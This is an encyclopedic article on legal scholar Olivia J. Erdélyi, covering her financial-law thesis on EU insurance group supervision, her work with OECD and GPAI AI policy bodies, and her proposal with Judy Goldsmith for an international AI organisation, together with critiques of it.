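# Olivia J. Erdélyi: legal and policy scholar of AI governance

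## Who is Olivia J. Erdélyi, and what was her work in financial law?

Olivia J. Erdélyi is a legal scholar who works on the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI), mainly at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand. She is known for proposing an intergovernmental organisation for AI, with the computer scientist Judy Goldsmith in 2018, and a fund to compensate people harmed by AI, with the mathematician Gábor Erdélyi. Her earlier work was in financial law, on how European authorities oversee insurance companies.

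Erdélyi took her doctorate in law at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf, with an oral examination in 2015. Her thesis covered both law and finance, and was supervised by Dirk Looschelders of the law faculty and Christoph J. Börner of the business and economics faculty. Springer published it in June 2016 as *Twin Peaks for Europe*. In the acknowledgements she thanks one former and several serving officials of the European Commission, the EU's executive, for expert comments. These officials were well informed but hardly neutral, because the Commission had drafted the proposal that the book defends.

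Before her university career, Erdélyi worked on corporate law and financial regulation at the Commission, the EU's Court of Justice and international law firms, according to The New Institute's *Olivia J. Erdélyi*, a profile from her time as a visitor at that research institute. The speaker page for the OECD's *International conference on AI in Work, Innovation, Productivity and Skills* lists the same employers, as does *Olivia Erdelyi*, a later profile by the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE). None of the three gives dates for these jobs or lists a degree earlier than her doctorate.

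### Insurance groups and their capital

In financial supervision, public authorities check that banks, insurers and securities firms follow the rules and stay solvent. For an insurer, they mainly check its capital, the amount by which its assets exceed what it expects to owe. Solvency II, the EU's insurance rulebook since 1 January 2016, sets two capital thresholds. An insurer that meets the Solvency Capital Requirement should survive all but the worst year in two hundred. The Minimum Capital Requirement is lower, and an insurer that falls below it and cannot get back above it loses its licence.

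The EU began to open its national insurance markets to one another in the 1970s, and large cross-border groups came to dominate them. Erdélyi starts from the oddity that the law treats these groups differently depending on their legal structure, even when they run the same business and face the same risks. A group that is a single company with branches abroad can move its money to whichever branch needs it. In other groups, a parent owns a separate company in each country. Each subsidiary is a legal person with its own policyholders, capital requirement and national supervisor, so the parent cannot freely shift capital from one to another.

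A group may still have good reasons to prefer subsidiaries. In practice, it works around the legal separation between its companies with internal transactions such as loans and reinsurance. Erdélyi complains that these arrangements accumulate until neither managers nor supervisors can easily follow them.

The Commission responded with the Group Support Regime in its draft of Solvency II. According to the trade-press article *Crunch time for Solvency II*, a subsidiary would hold only the minimum requirement itself and rely on its parent for the rest when needed. The parent would have to promise this support in writing, and the promise would count towards the subsidiary's full requirement.

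In a hypothetical example, a subsidiary has a Solvency Capital Requirement of €100 million, a Minimum Capital Requirement of €40 million and capital of €110 million. A storm costs it €30 million, leaving it with €80 million, which is €20 million short of the solvency requirement but well above the minimum. Its parent has €60 million to spare.

Without group support, the subsidiary has to close the gap on its own balance sheet. The parent can buy €20 million of new shares in it, though that money is then hard to get out, or the subsidiary can cut its risk by selling fewer policies. If the spare money is in a sister company, that company must pay it up to the parent, within the limits of its own capital requirement and its country's company law. With group support, the parent signs a binding promise of €20 million. The subsidiary then meets its requirement, and the cash can be used elsewhere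 in the group until the subsidiary needs it. If further losses reduced the subsidiary's capital to €30 million, a promise would no longer be enough, and the parent would have to send at least €10 million in cash.

Group support becomes both attractive to the industry and dangerous once a group has two such subsidiaries. Without it, they need €200 million in total. With it, each could hold €40 million while the parent kept €80 million to back promises worth €120 million, for a total of €160 million. The saving depends on the two not getting into trouble at the same time. If both call for their full €60 million, the parent is €40 million short, and the policyholders of at least one country are exposed. Erdélyi works through four kinds of breach in a hypothetical group, each with and without the regime. In two of them, the group as a whole falls below a threshold.

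### Why member states rejected group support

The proposal reached finance ministers in autumn 2008, weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed, when few governments were inclined to trust a foreign parent company's promise. Its opponents were states whose insurers were mostly subsidiaries of foreign groups. *Crunch time for Solvency II* counted 12 of them, led by Spain and Portugal, while Agence Europe's *Council disagrees with EP and Commission over supervision of pan-European insurance companies* (2008) reported "some 15".

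They feared that they would depend on supervisors in larger countries, and that capital might not arrive when a subsidiary needed it. The law firm Pinsent Masons also reported a worry that group support would move money out of the smaller states to the parent's home country, often Britain, France or Germany. Britain had an interest on both sides because it also hosted many foreign-owned subsidiaries. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, and the FSA, the financial supervisor at the time, stressed that the regime had to work "in stressed conditions" that could affect both parent and subsidiaries.

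A committee of the European Parliament backed the plan in October 2008 and added compulsory "colleges", standing bodies in which all the supervisors of a group would work together. Opponents were not persuaded, and France, which then chaired the negotiations among governments, circulated a text without the group support rules, as Insurance Regulation & Accounting's *Solvency II controversy risks delay* reported. An expert group under Jacques de Larosière, a former head of the International Monetary Fund, made a last attempt to revive them. It wanted a balanced form of group support, binding mediation between supervisors and harmonised guarantee schemes for insurance, according to World Insurance Report's *European Union report strengthens Solvency II case*. By 18 March 2009, Parliament had given up on group support, Agence Europe (2009) reported. It passed the directive without the rules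 and agreed to return to the matter in 2015, as the trade-press article *Solvency II passed without group support* noted.

As a compromise, a group that manages its risks centrally can instead apply for a special regime in which supervisors coordinate more closely in overseeing its subsidiaries, but the parent's promise does not count as capital.

### The plan for a European twin-peaks system

Erdélyi explains that governments rejected the proposal because they did not believe the legal framework needed to make group support safe was in place yet. Her explanation is somewhat kinder than the press reports of the time, which suggest that part of the quarrel was over who would hold power. But on her account, reform could solve the problem, and by the time she wrote, the EU had built much of the necessary framework for another industry.

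That machinery was the Banking Union, the euro area's response to its debt crisis. From 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) supervised the largest banks directly. A Single Resolution Board gained the power to restructure or wind up failing banks, with a fund that banks pay into. The Commission also proposed common deposit insurance, which governments had not adopted when the book came out. None of this applied to insurers, so Erdélyi claims only that similar arrangements, "if adopted in the insurance sector", could supply most of what group support had lacked.

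She proposes an Insurance Union and a Securities Union alongside the Banking Union, with a European supervisor, resolution authority and safety net for the two sectors. The plan addresses the objections of 2008. A small state would no longer depend on a large state's supervisor if both answered to a European body. A European resolution authority able to deal with a failing group as a whole would have less reason than a national one to keep the group's money in one country. If the parent company's money never came, the safety net would still protect the customers.

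The usual form of such a safety net is a guarantee scheme, a fund that compensates customers when a firm cannot. In deposit insurance, the familiar example, a country's banks pay levies into a fund. When one of them fails, the fund pays its depositors up to a fixed limit, so they don't have to wait for the bankruptcy to end. The fund then claims what it can from the failed bank's remaining assets. An insurance guarantee scheme does the same for policyholders. Under group support, customers rely on a single parent company, which may be in trouble itself, whereas a guarantee scheme spreads the cost over an industry. The known drawback is moral hazard, since firms and customers may take less care when others will bear the loss. Erdélyi later returned to the guarantee scheme as a model for compensating harm from AI.

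The book's title refers to "twin peaks", a way of dividing up financial supervision. Most countries used to have one authority for banks, one for insurers and one for securities markets. Under twin peaks, one authority watches whether firms are solvent, and another watches how they treat customers and markets. Australia moved to this model in 1998 and the Netherlands in 2002, according to Schoenmaker and Véron (2017), in *A 'twin peaks' vision for Europe*, a paper for the Brussels think tank Bruegel. They argue that the two tasks can conflict. A supervisor worried about a weak bank may overlook the sale of unsuitable products to its customers, because the profits strengthen the bank. A supervisor can also focus on conduct and neglect solvency, as the British supervisor, which had both jobs, arguably did before 2007 with banks such as Northern Rock.

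A pure version would put the solvency of banks and insurers under one European authority. The EU's founding treaty bars the ECB, the obvious candidate, from supervising insurers, so Schoenmaker and Véron treat a full merger of the two tasks as a distant goal. Erdélyi's hybrid version builds on the Banking Union and adds new bodies for the other sectors. In the book, the conduct authority is the European Conduct-Of-Business Regulator.

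Erdélyi acknowledges the limits of reforming how financial supervision is organised. She cites Masciandaro, Pansini and Quintyn (2013), who found that countries that had reformed their supervisory structures tended to fare worse in the financial crisis. This correlation does not prove that the reforms did harm, but anyone proposing another reform has to address it. Erdélyi responds that good structure is necessary but not sufficient, that other factors may matter as much or more, and that no single model suits every country.

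She also addresses a broader political objection to closer integration. The EU's members differ greatly in culture, economy and politics, and many people thought the crisis had shown the drawbacks of tying them together. Erdélyi calls this objection understandable but finds it one-sided, and she answers with an economic argument. The euro area is not an "optimum currency area", a region whose economies are similar or flexible enough for one currency to suit them all. A member in a slump cannot devalue or set its own interest rate. Other lasting monetary unions compensate with a shared budget and common political institutions, and she concludes that the euro area needs these too. She concedes that this was "politically hardly realistic" at the time. That concession matters because her argument answers the economic doubt better than the political one, and governments guarding their own powers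 had blocked group support.

Reviews of the book are hard to find, but it can be partly judged against later events. A European Commission report with data to the end of 2017 found no broad EU initiative on the resolution of insurers since Solvency II took effect, and no policy work on harmonising the rules for moving assets within groups. A directive published in January 2025 requires member states to set up resolution authorities for insurers, but these are national, whereas Erdélyi wanted a European one. Bruegel's *EU insurance union should follow the Fed* (2024) called for more centralised supervision, partly to make it easier to tailor capital requirements within large cross-border groups, which is close to the problem Erdélyi began with.

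### Hard law and soft law

Finance also clearly illustrates the distinction between hard and soft law, which recurs in Erdélyi's work on AI. Hard law consists of binding, precise rules that a third party has the power to interpret and enforce. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects and typically takes the form of recommendations, guidelines or standards.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a body of central banks and supervisors that meets in Switzerland, writes soft law. Its accords on bank capital are soft only in that they do not legally bind any state. Basel III, the accord that followed the financial crisis, is extremely detailed. The EU turned it into hard law by writing it into the Capital Requirements Regulation, which binds banks directly. Supervisors enforce the regulation, and the Court of Justice interprets it.

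International standards can change when they become law. While the EU was turning Basel III into law, its members agreed on the "Danish compromise", which lets a financial group count the same capital twice, once for its bank and once for its insurer. Schoenmaker and Véron criticise the practice because several groups that had double-counted went into the financial crisis with too little capital.

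## Where has she worked, and which AI policy bodies has she advised?

Erdélyi was at the University of Siegen in Germany when her first work on AI appeared, according to the affiliation on her 2018 paper with Goldsmith. She then moved to the University of Canterbury's law school in Christchurch, New Zealand, probably in 2018 or 2019. The OECD lists her as a Canterbury lecturer in an expert group that last met in February 2019, though it may have compiled the list later. Her papers list Canterbury as her affiliation from November 2019.

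Most of what is known about her career since then comes from short biographies on the websites of organisations that hosted her. People usually supply these themselves, and hers share whole sentences, so their agreement is little extra evidence that they are accurate. Several are undated. They are good evidence for her titles but weaker evidence for what she did.

### University posts

She was still a lecturer at Canterbury in February 2021, when she spoke at an OECD conference. By November 2022 she was a senior lecturer, according to the Center for Science and Thought's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an announcement of her lecture at the University of Bonn. Her later IPIE profile gives her title as "Senior Lecturer Above the Bar", the upper part of that grade in New Zealand. The latest dated record of her employment appears to be the University of Canterbury's *2025 Faculty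 of Law Academic Staff Achievements & Out and About* (2026), from 27 January 2026. It lists her among the law staff and reports that she won the AI in Law award at the 2025 Women in AI (Asia Pacific) Awards.

In October 2022 she became the first Mercator Visiting Professor for AI in the Human Context at Bonn. The post is part of a research programme, funded by the German foundation Stiftung Mercator, in which Bonn and the University of Cambridge study how ideas about human beings shape digital technology. On 4 November she lectured there on how different disciplines and interest groups can work together on AI regulation. The same month she joined The New Institute's "Socio-Economic Transformation" programme as a visitor.

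Her later IPIE profile still lists the Bonn professorship as current. But the Center for Science and Thought's page *Kalindi Vora* lists another scholar with the same title for May to July of 2024 and 2025. Either several people can hold the title at once or the IPIE profile is out of date.

Her biographies also credit her with a background in AI, economics and political science as well as law. Her doctorate covered law and finance. The New Institute lists a 2020 computing paper she wrote with Gábor Erdélyi and three others. It is about how computationally hard it is to rig the result of judgment aggregation, which combines several people's yes-or-no opinions into a group verdict.

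### Company, consulting and auditing work

While lecturing at Canterbury, Erdélyi was also Director of Ethics and Policy at Soul Machines, an Auckland company that makes human-like AI assistants. A 2021 paper and a 2022 OECD conference programme list the affiliation. By November 2022, her Bonn biography described the job as a past position. These sources don't describe any policy she wrote or product she changed there.

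The Bonn biography also lists her as Partner, AI Ethics and Governance, at PHI Institute and as a consultant to the OECD. The later IPIE profile still lists the partnership as current, but lists the consultancy as a past role. It is also the only profile that lists her as a lead auditor at SGS, a large inspection and certification company. An earlier IPIE profile does not mention SGS, so she probably took on this role after the others.

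SGS's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* describes how SGS audits organisations' management of AI against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard. The standard sets requirements for how an organisation sets up, runs and keeps improving that management. Auditors therefore examine procedures and records, so a certificate does not show that any particular AI system is safe. Erdélyi's profile does not list the standards she audits against or the organisations she has audited.

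She has combined teaching, public advice, company work and auditing, some at the same time. This is common in AI policy, where few people know both the law and the technology, and the OECD recruits experts from companies as well as universities. Her mix of roles affects how to read the OECD's membership lists, which placed her under New Zealand in its first expert group and under "Business" in a later one. Her undated OECD profile keeps the business label, although it names only her university posts. The label may date from her time at Soul Machines.

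### The OECD's first expert group

The OECD is an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries that publishes research and agrees common policy standards. In 2018 its digital policy committee set up an informal expert group on AI, known as AIGO, to propose a set of principles. The group had more than 50 members and met four times between September 2018 and February 2019, according to the OECD's text of the resulting Recommendation.

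Erdélyi is the only member listed under New Zealand. Some governments sent officials, such as the Korean vice-minister who chaired the group, while others relied on academics, such as Japan's two professors. The OECD thanks all the members but does not record what each contributed. Erdélyi is not among the people it names as moderators of the two subgroups, which covered what AI is and the life cycle of an AI system.

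The group produced a shared description of an AI system and its stages, from design to operation. The OECD says this work "informed the draft Recommendation", which its governing council adopted on 22 May 2019. The Recommendation contains the OECD AI Principles. Five are for anyone who builds or runs AI systems and cover matters such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Another five are for governments, on matters such as research funding and skills. The OECD's 36 members and six other countries signed up, as reported in AIhub's *Forty-two countries adopt new OECD principles on artificial intelligence* (2019).

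An OECD Recommendation is soft law. Governments that adhere to it make a political commitment that no court can enforce. The experts only advised the governments that adopted the text.

In 2022 the OECD gave the name AIGO to an official working party made up mainly of national officials in charge of AI policy, according to the OECD's *About AIGO*. Biographies that call Erdélyi a member of the "OECD Expert Group on AI (AIGO)" refer to the earlier, informal group.

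### ONE AI and the classification of AI systems

After the principles were adopted, the OECD turned the experiment into a standing network of experts, ONE AI, which first met in early 2020. Under the OECD's (2024) terms of reference, members serve unpaid for a year at a time. Governments, business associations, trade unions and other groups nominate them, and the OECD's staff can invite more. Each expert group meets online for about 90 minutes every six to eight weeks. Members are supposed to avoid conflicts of interest, and can step out of a discussion if one arises. They do not represent the OECD and cannot issue official guidance on its behalf.

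Erdélyi's best-documented contribution to any of these bodies was to ONE AI's working group on classifying AI systems. She was on the OECD panel that discussed the group's draft on 2 February 2021. In the final *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems*, the OECD (2022) wrote that the work had "benefited significantly" from the contributions of 26 people, including Erdélyi. More than 60 experts took part, so this credit is somewhat more than routine. She is not on the separate list of people who researched and drafted the main sections.

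The framework is a questionnaire for policymakers. They first ask whom an AI system affects, and whether people can opt out or challenge its output. They then answer questions about the setting, such as the industry and whether a breakdown would disrupt an essential service. Next, they record where the data come from, whether the data identify anyone, whether the model follows human-written rules or learns from data, and whether it keeps learning once in use. The last part covers what the system does and how far it acts without human involvement. The worked examples include a credit-scoring system, of the kind a bank might use to decide on loans, and GPT-3, the OpenAI language model released in 2020, whose autonomy the OECD rated as low.

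The resulting structured description makes it easier for the policymaker to see which of the OECD principles are at stake. Like the principles, the framework is voluntary. It does not sort systems into risk levels or prescribe how to handle them, and the OECD left a method for assessing risk to a later phase. By the time the framework was published, two British health bodies, the medicines regulator and the institute that advises on which treatments are worth funding, were adapting it to help sort technologies for assessment.

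Erdélyi's OECD profile also lists her in the network's newer group on AI risk and accountability. According to the OECD's *AI Risk & Accountability*, this group compares the main frameworks for managing AI risk, looks for ways to make them compatible and promotes accountability for harm. The subject is close to her work on liability, but the profile records only her membership.

### The Global Partnership on AI

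The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) brought governments and outside experts together to put the OECD principles into practice through research and trial projects. Harayama and Bauer, two of the chairs of GPAI's future-of-work group, explain in *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on the future of work* that the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat and that centres in Paris and Montreal supported its experts.

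Erdélyi belonged to GPAI's Future of Work Working Group, which studied how AI affects workers and workplaces. She is the only expert listed for New Zealand in both the 2021 and 2022 editions of the *Future of Work Working Group Report*. The group had 34 experts in 2021 and 36 in 2022.

For one project, the group sent students into companies to find out how those companies were using AI. From 30 interviews in 2021, the group concluded that most trials worked but went no further, often because the company would have had to reorganise the work around the new system. At a nuclear power plant, for example, a tool for analysing incidents gave the technician more to think about than one person could manage. By November 2022 the group had collected almost 140 cases.

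A second project produced ten principles for fair work with AI, among them explaining how systems work, avoiding inappropriate uses and strengthening workers' collective voice. The team interviewed 21 people from stakeholder organisations, held a focus group and then surveyed 117 more people. A third project built a prototype of an online laboratory for trying out AI at work.

Both reports name the project leaders, and Erdélyi is not among them. The 2022 report mentions that the group had prepared student interviews in New Zealand. As the group's only New Zealand expert, she may well have helped, but the report does not name the people who did this work. GPAI's experts could make practical recommendations, but these did not bind governments or employers. Each report carries a notice that it reflects the experts' own opinions.

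GPAI merged with the OECD in mid-2024, as noted in GPAI's *Generative AI and the Future of Work Global Dialogue* (2024), and its name now refers to a partnership within the OECD. Erdélyi's Bonn biography from November 2022 lists her GPAI role as current, and the earlier of her two IPIE profiles lists it as past. That profile is undated, so it does not show whether she left before the merger.

### New Zealand groups, standards bodies and the IPIE

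Her other memberships are less well documented. By 2021 she belonged to the AI Forum of New Zealand's working group "Forging a Coordinated AI Strategy for ...", according to her OECD speaker biography. The forum is an association of companies, universities and public bodies. It can publish proposals and lobby for them, but only the government can adopt a national strategy.

The same biography mentions an AI policy initiative of the World Economic Forum and the New Zealand government. Later versions call it "Reimagining Regulation for the Age of AI: New Zealand Pilot Project". Because the government was a partner, the project could influence policy more directly than the AI Forum's group. But a pilot of this kind creates no legal duties, and the biographies describe Erdélyi only as "involved".

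Erdélyi is a member of the Law and Policy Strategy Group of the IPIE, an international organisation of researchers who assess the evidence on threats to the information environment, such as disinformation and biased algorithms. The IPIE is independent of governments, and its findings have no authority beyond the scientific evidence supporting them.

Since November 2022, her biographies have also described her as an expert in the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEEE, a professional association of engineers, both of which write technical standards. The biographies do not name a committee or standard at either body, so there is no basis for crediting her with a particular text, including ISO/IEC 42001, which SGS uses.

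Standards are voluntary, but they can bind companies in practice. A customer can write one into a contract, or a public authority can require a certificate from bidders. If a statute refers to a standard, a company that ignores it may find it harder to prove that it has complied with the law.

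## What international AI agency did she and Judy Goldsmith propose?

Judy Goldsmith has taught computer science at the University of Kentucky since 1993. She trained as a mathematician and studies decision-making, including how hard it is for a computer to plan under uncertainty and how groups can combine their members' preferences. She also teaches computer ethics through science fiction and co-wrote a 2023 textbook on the method, according to the University of Kentucky's *Bio*.

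There seems to be no record of how Judy Goldsmith and Olivia Erdélyi came to work together, but Gábor Erdélyi is a likely link. Goldsmith's short CV, the University of Kentucky's *Bio, Judy Goldsmith*, lists a 2014 paper on the mathematics of lobbying that she wrote with him and four others.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith published their proposal under the same title as a conference paper in 2018, a revised manuscript in 2020 and a journal article in 2022. The proposal changed over the three versions.

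### The case for acting early

Erdélyi and Goldsmith (2018), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, start from the effects that one country's AI rules have in others. Suppose one country requires the maker of a medical diagnosis tool to keep patients' data so that auditors can trace its errors, and another requires the maker to delete it. A company that sells in both countries cannot obey both laws with one product. Once each country has its own law, neither will want to change it. They therefore want governments to talk before adopting policies that "may be hard to rescind without political damage". They cite the then-recent turmoil in financial markets, Erdélyi's earlier subject, as a warning of what happens when regulators are unprepared.

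They also explain why international rules often fail, drawing on work by the socio-legal scholars Terence Halliday and Gregory Shaffer. Such rules pass back and forth between international and national bodies until they settle. This process can break down if governments disagree about what the problem is, or if negotiators agree on vague wording that each country then applies differently. A group that lost in the international negotiations, or was left out of them, may also be strong enough at home to block the result. Erdélyi and Goldsmith conclude that companies and academics should be involved from the start, along with officials.

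Their solution is the International Artificial Intelligence Organization (IAIO), an intergovernmental body that would serve as a forum for debate and set standards.

### Six trade-offs

Erdélyi and Goldsmith take six trade-offs from the literature on international institutions and apply each to AI to decide what kind of body the IAIO should be. The options range from hard law and formal organisations to soft law and informal groups. Formal organisations, such as the WTO, have a founding treaty and a permanent staff. Members of informal groups, such as the Basel Committee, share a purpose but have no treaty.

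| Trade-off | Reasons for a formal body | Reasons for an informal body |
|---|---|---|
| Binding commitment or flexibility | AI will affect every state, and violations will be hard to detect | Nobody can foresee the problems yet, and states will disagree about them |
| Delegated authority or state autonomy | States competing for advantage will be tempted to break the rules | Some uses of AI touch national security, where states are reluctant to give up control |
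| Collective or close control of information | States must share information if others are to check that they comply with a treaty | States are usually secretive about powerful technologies |
| Low costs later or low costs at the start | Standard procedures save effort once states agree | Agreement is a long way off, and unregulated AI may do harm in the meantime |
| Complex or minimal administration | Binding rules need oversight, enforcement and a way to settle disputes | The body must first work out its purpose, members and agenda |
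| Routine work or managing uncertainty | Shared ideas and habits could later support more formal cooperation | AI is new, complex and controversial |

Erdélyi and Goldsmith prefer the informal option for now in every row, mostly because states are not ready for anything else. On delegated authority, they find that an organisation with binding powers to make rules, settle disputes and enforce its decisions would be "better suited" to the job, and they set it aside only because governments would not agree to it. The informal IAIO is therefore a second-best choice that they hope will lead to something stronger.

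Erdélyi and Goldsmith's reasoning is not entirely consistent. Under the first trade-off, they expect states to "wish to cooperate sincerely", because none can escape the changes AI will bring. Under the second, they expect states to have strong incentives to cheat. Both could be true of different states or different uses of AI, but they do not say which, and a body without enforcement powers would suit only cases where states want to cooperate.

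At first, the IAIO would issue recommendations, guidelines and standards to help national policymakers. Experts in AI, law, politics and ethics would help plan it, and it would regularly consult companies, academics and public bodies. Its members would decide whether it later became a formal organisation.

As a precedent for such a change, Erdélyi and Goldsmith cite the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which began in 1947 and gradually became the WTO, founded in 1995. The example supports them only in part. GATT had little formal organisation, but its tariff commitments were binding from the beginning, whereas the IAIO would have started with neither strong institutions nor binding rules. The change also took almost half a century, a long time for a technology that they describe as moving too fast for regulators. They acknowledge that other paths can work. The Basel Committee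 has stayed informal, and in chemical weapons control an informal group of exporting countries works alongside a formal treaty organisation.

### A neutral host, industry and sovereignty

Erdélyi developed the idea on her own in *Regulation* (Erdélyi, 2018), an input paper for a study of AI by the Australian Council of Learned Academies. The paper is dated 5 August 2018 and gives her affiliation as the University of Canterbury, so she had taken up her post there by then.

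Erdélyi also considers where the IAIO should be based. She wants a neutral host, to limit political conflict, and suggests Switzerland, New Zealand or Australia. She argues that New Zealand and Australia are fairly small and on good terms with other countries, and could begin by inviting governments to an informal conference. However, both share intelligence with the United States, Britain and Canada in the "Five Eyes" alliance, so China might not regard either as neutral.

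She also gives industry a larger role than the conference paper did. She argues that governments cannot write good AI policy alone, because companies and universities have most of the expertise. In New Zealand, the AI Forum could become a self-regulatory association. It would begin as a place to exchange information and might later make and enforce rules, monitor members and settle disputes. If that worked, Australia and New Zealand could propose that the Partnership on AI, an international industry consortium, have similar powers until governments had a body of their own.

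Erdélyi accepts that people have reason to worry about the power of large technology companies, but she thinks complete control over them is unrealistic and an adversarial relationship harms both sides. She leaves open how much state oversight the association would need, "if any", which is a large gap in a plan that might let companies enforce rules on themselves.

In the 2018 conference paper, Erdélyi and Goldsmith treat states' reluctance to give up control as a fact to plan around. Erdélyi goes further in *The case for a global AI framework*, an article for the Brussels think tank Friends of Europe that seems to date from 2019. She asks whether states can still invoke sovereignty to justify unilateral decisions that affect the whole world, but she does not answer the question or propose a legal limit. She also says that the framework could belong to "a new or an existing" intergovernmental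 organisation, which is the main change in the next version of the proposal.

### From a new agency to an existing one

By May 2020, when Erdélyi and Goldsmith finished their revised version, several organisations had taken up AI policy. The authors now thought it counterproductive to add another if one of these could do the IAIO's work. They considered four main candidates:

- **OECD.AI**, the policy observatory that the OECD launched in February 2020. It was informal but had an established organisation behind it, with a long record of setting standards. Its weakness was that it would have to find a way to represent countries outside the OECD.
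- **UNESCO**, the UN's education, science and culture agency, which had begun a two-year project on a global standard for AI ethics. The project looked narrower than the OECD's, but UNESCO's membership was truly global and it could widen its mandate.
- **The Global Governance on AI Roundtable**, which had met in Dubai in 2018 and 2019. Its primary aim was to help the United Arab Emirates with its own AI strategy. A forum outside the West might nonetheless attract countries that distrusted the usual venues, and it had no old habits to overcome.
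- **The Global Partnership on AI**, a French and Canadian initiative. Its structure, mandate and political support were still too unclear to judge.

Erdélyi and Goldsmith ruled out the World Economic Forum as the lead body because it is not intergovernmental, European institutions because they represent only Europe, and the G7 and G20 because these work best as flexible groups with a broad agenda.

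Erdélyi and Goldsmith describe the strengths of each of the four candidates without ranking them, and say that much will depend on politics. Erdélyi knew one candidate, the OECD, from serving in the expert group that helped prepare its AI Principles. The revised proposal no longer demands a new institution, but it still insists that a single intergovernmental agency take the lead, to divide the work and prevent duplication.

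The 2020 version adds the argument that good regulation is a joint product of officials, companies, academics and citizens, because governments no longer have the knowledge or resources to regulate complex fields alone. Many people, and businesses in particular, think of regulation as binding rules that the state imposes on them. Erdélyi and Goldsmith argue that companies that saw it as a joint effort would join in early and help to shape the rules.

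Safety is their main example. A company may save money by cutting corners, but accidents destroy public trust, and without trust nobody buys the product. The argument holds better for an industry than for a single company. A careless firm keeps all of its savings but shares the loss of trust with its competitors. It may therefore still profit from carelessness, which is a traditional reason for binding rules.

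Erdélyi and Goldsmith also complain that the people who need to cooperate do not understand one another. Businesses find governments ignorant and slow, academics see others struggle with problems that research has already solved, and governments lack the money and expertise to keep up. Erdélyi and Goldsmith want officials to consult technical experts and to approach other groups with a clear and realistic agenda. They rely mainly on their own experience of policy groups, some of which were losing enthusiasm because they produced so little. They expected this to continue "as the AI-hype continues to wane", but the arrival of ChatGPT two years later proved that forecast wrong.

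The final version appeared in *Government Information Quarterly* in October 2022. According to its abstract, countries cannot deal with AI's challenges effectively without sincere international coordination, backed by sound governance at national, regional and international levels. The abstract also calls for an international framework to lead the effort to create consistent rules, and describes poor communication, including a mistaken view of regulation, as an underestimated obstacle.

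The abstract also lists "agency problems present in regulation" among the difficulties, which the 2020 abstract did not. In economics, an agency problem arises when one party acts for another but has different interests or better information. For example, a regulator is supposed to act for the public but may favour the industry it oversees, and the public may be unable to tell. This bears directly on Erdélyi and Goldsmith's plan, because the more companies help to write the rules, the more chances they have to shape them in their own favour. The article also adds a simplified impact assessment, which compares options for the framework's design. Its abstract no longer mentions a new agency.

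### Objections to a central body

The proposal has received modest attention from scholars. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) cite the IAIO as an example of a call for a central body, then use the history of other international organisations to weigh the pros and cons of centralisation in general.

They find that a central body has some clear advantages. It carries more political weight. The WTO, for example, is so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of clashing with its rules. Taking part in one body also costs less than taking part in many, which matters most to poorer states and to civil society groups that cannot send people to every meeting.

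However, central institutions are slow to build. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force. GATT itself slowed as it grew. In 1947, 19 countries agreed on tariff cuts in eight months, while the round that began in 1986 took 91 months with 125 parties. A central body also gives lobbyists only one institution to win over, and if it proves ineffective, it may block better attempts, which Cihon and colleagues call "a fate worse than fragmentation".

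The IAIO's informal start is a partial answer, since it would need no treaty or ratification. Cihon and colleagues agree that informal groups can react faster, but they mean small groups of like-minded states, and the IAIO was meant for the whole world. They also describe a dilemma between breadth and depth, in which strict rules drive states away and wide membership weakens the rules. Erdélyi and Goldsmith would in effect start with breadth and add depth later, but nothing in their plan would make states accept the stricter rules, and the states leading in AI would have the least reason to. The 2020 revision came out three months after this critique and does not cite it.

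Other critics argue that AI is too varied for one agency. Wu and Liu (2023), in *A Comprehensive Review and Systematic Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Regulation Policies*, compare it with nuclear technology, which the International Atomic Energy Agency oversees. Nuclear inspectors know where to look because there are about 440 power reactors and nine states with nuclear weapons, whereas AI is in countless products and carries many kinds of risk. Nabil, in *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, adds that an agency with such a broad remit would struggle with the UN's divided membership. Neither criticism is aimed specifically at the IAIO, and a forum that issues guidelines doesn't need to inspect anything. Both criticisms would be stronger if the IAIO later gained enforcement powers. Even then, as Cihon and colleagues point out, a central body could limit itself to high-risk uses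 or to the computing hardware behind AI.

In *International AI Institutions*, Maas and Villalobos (2023) reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven types. They place Erdélyi and Goldsmith's IAIO among bodies that build political consensus and set norms, and they found few detailed critiques of this type. The usual worries are that a broad membership agrees only on the lowest common denominator and that non-binding agreements change little. They also describe a later, different "IAIO", the International AI Organization proposed by Robert Trager and others, which would certify whether countries meet international standards and rely on trade barriers against those that do not. That proposal depends on the kind of enforcement that Erdélyi and Goldsmith thought governments would refuse.

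Some writers have reached similar conclusions without citing the pair. In *A Global Administrative Law for an Era of AI*, published in The Regulatory Review, the law professor José Ignacio Hernández proposes starting with general legal principles, then moving to soft law, and finally creating a global agency with the power to make rules, which he calls the hardest step.

### How today's bodies compare

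By 2026 several organisations were doing parts of the work that Erdélyi and Goldsmith had in mind. The closest match to the IAIO as a forum is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first brought together political leaders, policymakers, academics and civil society in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Switzerland was the first country Erdélyi had named as a neutral host. At the meeting, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its preliminary report on the technology's risks and opportunities. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) traces both bodies to a report by the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI. Unlike the panel, which supplies evidence, the IAIO would also have set standards.

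The nearest soft-law equivalents are the OECD's AI Principles and UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which came out of the project that Erdélyi and Goldsmith had considered in 2020. UNESCO has the wider membership. The OECD has the larger network of AI experts and has absorbed the Global Partnership on AI, another of the four candidates from 2020.

None of these bodies leads the others, as the IAIO or its substitute was supposed to. Together they are closer to what political scientists call a "regime complex", overlapping institutions with no one in charge, which Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected for AI. Some experts still want a central agency. In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) urged governments in July 2026 to use the Geneva meetings to begin building one. A few days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested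 a forum led by the United States, which would not meet Erdélyi's condition of a neutral host.

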